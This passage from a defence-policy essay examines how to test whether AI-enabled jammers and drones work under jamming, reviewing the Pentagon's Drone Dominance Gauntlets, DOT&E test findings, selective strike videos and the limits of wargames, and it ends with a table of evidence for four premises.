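A fair test of a learning jammer has to include signals its developers have never seen. An independent team would design several new radar modes and keep them off the air until the day of the test. Aircraft would then fly against them, and for each flight a computer would randomly choose whether the jammer used the learning software, an ordinary threat library or a simple fixed rule. The transmitter and antenna would stay the same throughout, because a stronger transmitter could be mistaken for better software.

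The testers would measure the jammer's effect at the radar, for instance by how long its crew could track the aircraft well enough to guide a missile. As in a war, the jammer would not receive this information. The software would also have to succeed in the time a real engagement lasts.

The radar crew should be free to change tactics, including by pretending that the jamming has worked. The first flights would show how well the software handles a surprise, and later ones whether its advantage lasts once the crew understands it. If the developers and the radar team could both change their software between rounds, the trial would also give some evidence about the countermeasure cycle, and so about premise 3.

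The number of different radars matters most in this trial, because even a million pulses from two radars would test the system against only those two. Recent tests of EW systems for American ships had only two threat models that US intelligence had validated, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). A system that could handle only half of all enemy radars would still have a one-in-four chance of handling both radars in a test of two.

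Even a good trial would leave one gap, because friendly engineers would invent the new signals, and they may think more like the jammer's developers than a Chinese radar designer does.

A cyber trial needs the same kind of opponent. The AI Security Institute's hardest range would test premise 1 much better if a security team defended it.

### How American drones have done in trials

The most informative public account of American drones under jamming comes from a four-day test at a range near Fairbanks, Alaska, in June 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, tested two long-range attack drones while jammers disrupted their navigation and communications. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) reports that Red Dragon, made by the company AV, repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. The other drone, Dragoon's Sender, flew past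 its target and burst into flames. Both got closer to their targets by the end, but neither performed well under jamming.

Trent Emeneker, who led the project, said it was too early to tell why, because the effects of jamming and software bugs were hard to separate. Flights with the jammers off would help separate them. Albon doesn't give the number of launches or hits, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The trial is also well over a year old, which is a long time for this technology.

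A lack of practice may be one reason for the poor results. Most commercial firms had no access to test ranges with the conditions their drones might face in the field, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025).

#### The first Drone Dominance competition

Drone Dominance has several rounds, called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the drones and help score them, and the Pentagon buys from the companies that do best. Gauntlet I lasted 14 days at Fort Benning, Georgia, and ended on 1 March 2026. About 100 service members took part, with only two hours of training on each drone.

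The operators also had to say whether they would take each drone into battle. According to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, programme manager Travis Metz found that their answers correlated with every other measure. That is reassuring, but the operators answered after each mission, so they already knew roughly how the drone had done. Weather and differences between operators also affected the scores.

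A fibre-optic drone from the British company Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner SkyFall won with 99.3 points out of 100. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes the win to heavy electronic warfare in which radio-controlled rivals lost control. But the long-range flights took place in a "non-jamming environment", according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. Metz also told the senators that the programme would start denying drones satellite navigation and communications in the second round.

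The cable probably helped because the drones flew in a Georgia forest, which Metz called a very difficult place for radio. Whether or not it helped, the result is little evidence about AI. Metz described the rankings as a snapshot of how the invited companies performed in particular missions, and said they did not identify the best drones in the industry.

#### The second competition

In August, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies at Fort Carson, Colorado, during Gauntlet II, part of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Officials reported that all 11 types in the long-range test reached 15 kilometres, compared with Gauntlet I, where only 24 per cent of drones reached 10 kilometres.

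The apparently enormous improvement may partly reflect a difference in what the two figures count. The earlier figure is a share of drones, whereas the later one counts types of drone, and a type could qualify if only one of its drones succeeded. If each type made 20 attempts, each with a 24 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 11 types would succeed at least once would be about 96 per cent. The drones probably did improve, since companies had six months to work on them and had to pass a qualifying round, but the published figures do not show by how much. The terrain was also different, and the organisers had promised operators four days with the drones beforehand instead of two hours.

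It is also unclear how much jamming the drones faced. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* described a plan for continuous electronic warfare against their command links and satellite navigation. But after the event, ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* described separate lanes for electronic warfare and other counter-drone systems. If most drones flew the main missions outside those lanes, the rankings may be little evidence of resistance to jamming.

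Neither Harper nor ExecutiveGov gives separate hit rates for flights with and without jamming. Each type of drone flew about 81 sorties on average. If the organisers had divided these equally between day and night, and between jamming and no jamming, each type would have made about 20 flights in each of the four conditions.

In the Pentagon's drone competition, Neros came first in close-quarters combat and third in long-range attack with its Archer AI, which has terminal guidance. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from the company. The rankings fit the view that terminal guidance helps, but the published accounts don't mention any comparison flights with the Archer's software off, and some rivals may have had similar software. Rankings also depend on the missions. Skycutter, the clear winner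 of Gauntlet I, came fourth in long-range attack and did not place in close-quarters combat.

#### Reports from Ukraine

Reports of American drones failing in Ukraine are mostly anecdotes. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the March hearing that she saw a room full of drones on a visit to Odesa and learned that none were American. Her hosts said American drones cost too much and were not advanced enough. In 2024 the head of Skydio, an American drone maker, acknowledged to *The Wall Street Journal* that one of its models had not been very successful at the front.

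These reports are evidence against a current American lead in small drones, and Metz agreed that Ukraine makes the best in the world. The reports are weaker evidence about AI, because a drone can fail for many other reasons, such as a high price or a radio link that is easy to jam. Shield AI also says its V-BAT had some success in Ukraine.

### What the Pentagon's test office found

DOT&E has a better reason to report failures than the companies and armed services do, because Congress created it to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In fiscal year 2025 it judged the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. It had enough information to assess the effectiveness of 11 systems, and rated four effective, four partly effective and three not effective.

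Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had rated 53 per cent of systems effective. Four out of 11 is only 36 per cent, but so small a sample is compatible with a long-run rate of about 15 to 65 per cent, so there may have been no decline. Most of these systems have little to do with AI, but their record is still a useful starting point. Nearly half of the earlier systems fell short in operational testing, and a new AI weapon tested only by its maker deserves at least as much doubt.

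The Army's 2024 test of IFPC, a ground launcher meant to shoot down cruise missiles and drones, illustrates the limits of simulation. The plan relied on a large set of simulated engagements, but the software failed to simulate the missile's flight in most of them, so DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, had to base its assessment of effectiveness on two live missile tests. The Army still sent prototypes to South Korea. Soldiers defeated some of the threats in the live tests, but DOT&E wants more live tests, including some against several targets at once under electronic and cyber attack.

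Tests of EW equipment on open-air ranges have produced mixed results. FlightGlobal reported that the new jamming pod for the Navy's EA-18G performed as well as the old one, and sometimes better, against the threats in the test. But DOT&E judged it too unreliable for operational missions. A new missile for attacking radars succeeded in only one of three tests. Both results show how a weapon can fail for reasons unrelated to how intelligent its software is, though neither measures learning in combat.

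The test ranges are another weakness. DOT&E wants more and better imitations of enemy radars and jammers, including equipment that testers can quickly reprogram. A fair test of cognitive EW would need reprogrammable equipment, because the opposing crew must be able to change its signals.

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, has lost many of its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that DOT&E had removed 90 programmes from its oversight list after Defense Secretary Hegseth reorganised the office. Some were removed for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports that the GAO found gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning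 its own oversight* reports that the GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls but did not identify any that had.

Other parts of the Pentagon are testing more systematically. In an exercise in Lithuania this year, American and allied forces assessed more than 20 systems for stopping drones. The exercise was the first to use new common test standards, which combine instrument readings with soldiers' opinions, according to the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Enables Standardized Counter-UAS Assessment*. The standards make it easier for the services to share data and compare systems, but the announcement contains no results.

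### Why outsiders see so little

Governments have good reasons for secrecy. If an army published its drones' hit rate under each type of jamming, the enemy would know which jammer to buy. DOT&E puts the details of the IFPC trial in a classified report for a similar reason. The best evidence on premise 1 may therefore exist where no one outside government can check it.

Armies choose which strike videos to release, so the videos don't show how often drones hit their targets. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, hits 150 targets and publishes its 50 best videos. Viewers see 50 hits and no misses. They would see the same thing if better software raised the number of hits to 750.

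Video evidence can also understate the effect of AI. A drone that loses its radio link and then hits the target by itself cannot send back footage of the impact. Unless a second drone films the strike, an army that counts only hits on video will miss some of those that depended most on the software.

Sellers have an interest in good results, and in Drone Dominance a company's rank determines how many drones the Pentagon orders from it. After Gauntlet II, Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range test, said its drones had proved reliable "under heavily contested conditions". Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company that supplied jammers for the same event, said its equipment had suppressed drones. According to 24tv.ua's *Украинские силы РЭБ подавляли сигналы дронов на военной базе США*, Phantom Defense did not publish how many drones it stopped, which models they were or what share of its attempts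 succeeded. Both companies may be right, because the jammers could have stopped other companies' drones, but a reader cannot tell without those details.

Buyers also want their programmes to look successful. In one article, the Department of War promises that Drone Dominance will give troops "a decisive advantage on the modern battlefield", but no Gauntlet could test whether it gives an advantage over a whole rival power.

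A government that hopes to deter an attack has reason to advertise its new weapons even if they work poorly, while one planning a surprise has reason to hide weapons that work well. Intelligence agencies and armed forces can also gain money and influence by overstating an enemy's progress. A Chinese parade of autonomous drones is therefore weak evidence that they work, and the lack of any public sign of a Chinese jammer that learns is weak evidence that China does not have one.

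### What wargames can and cannot establish

In a wargame, people play the commanders and political leaders on each side, and umpires or a computer decide the results of their moves. Wargames are among the few ways to study a war between great powers without fighting one. They are good at exposing problems planners overlooked.

RAND and a Pentagon counter-drone office ran six exercises on defending American bases at home. The most striking problems were legal. According to Defense-Aerospace's *RAND and Joint Counter‑UAS Office Run Six Exercises on Homeland Drone Defense*, a major at Fort Bliss chose not to jam an intruding drone because local rules treated interference with signals as vandalism, so a better jammer would not have helped. The exercises are useful evidence on organisation, but not on how well counter-drone weapons work.

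A wargame cannot show how well a weapon works, because the organisers have to assume its performance in advance. If they give each drone a 75 per cent chance of hitting and the side with the drones wins, the win is not evidence that real drones hit 75 per cent of the time.

Perhaps the best way to use wargames to test premise 2 is to change one assumption and play again. Suppose an invasion fleet fails to land when the defenders' drones hit 75 per cent of the time, and also fails when they hit 25 per cent. The hit rate then probably doesn't decide that campaign, at least within the rules of the game. If the result changes with the hit rate, better drones might be decisive, and a field trial that measures the true rate becomes much more valuable.

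A few war games cannot give a reliable probability of victory. Each game takes a lot of time, and players learn from one game to the next. For a 2023 study, researchers at CSIS simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, an unusually high number for a war game. Repetition reduces the effect of luck and of odd decisions by individual players, but an error in the rules affects every game, even if a computer plays thousands of them.

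Wargames also tend to leave out whatever the players have not imagined. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded American forces in the Pacific during the Second World War, later said that games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. A new way of using drones could be a similar surprise. Testing premise 4 with wargames is even harder, because a player who risks nuclear war in a game does not risk losing a real city.

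### Observations that would change the estimate

The table lists an observation for and against each premise.

| Premise | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI makes these systems work much better against an enemy who resists | In a large randomised trial, autonomy at least doubles the hit rate under jamming, even after the opposing team has had weeks to adapt | The gain mostly disappears once the opposing team changes its jamming or decoys | Only if the organisers publish all the launches; wreckage and videos give hints |
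| 2. Those gains decide campaigns and not only engagements | An army with better AI, but no more troops or weapons than before, breaks a long stalemate and achieves its war aims | An army keeps a large lead in drones for a year but cannot move the front or obtain the terms it wants | Mostly, because satellite images and peace terms are public, though the cause would remain in dispute |
| 3. The rival cannot counter or copy them in time | A capable enemy has known about a system for a year, and its losses to that system have not fallen | The enemy fields an effective counter or a good copy within weeks | Partly, from captured equipment and interception rates, but not for systems that a state keeps secret until a war |
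| 4. The advantage holds against a state with nuclear weapons | One state tracks all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers continuously for months | A state that is winning with conventional weapons stops short of its aims because of a nuclear threat | Almost certainly not the tracking; the halt would be visible, but the reasons for it might stay secret |
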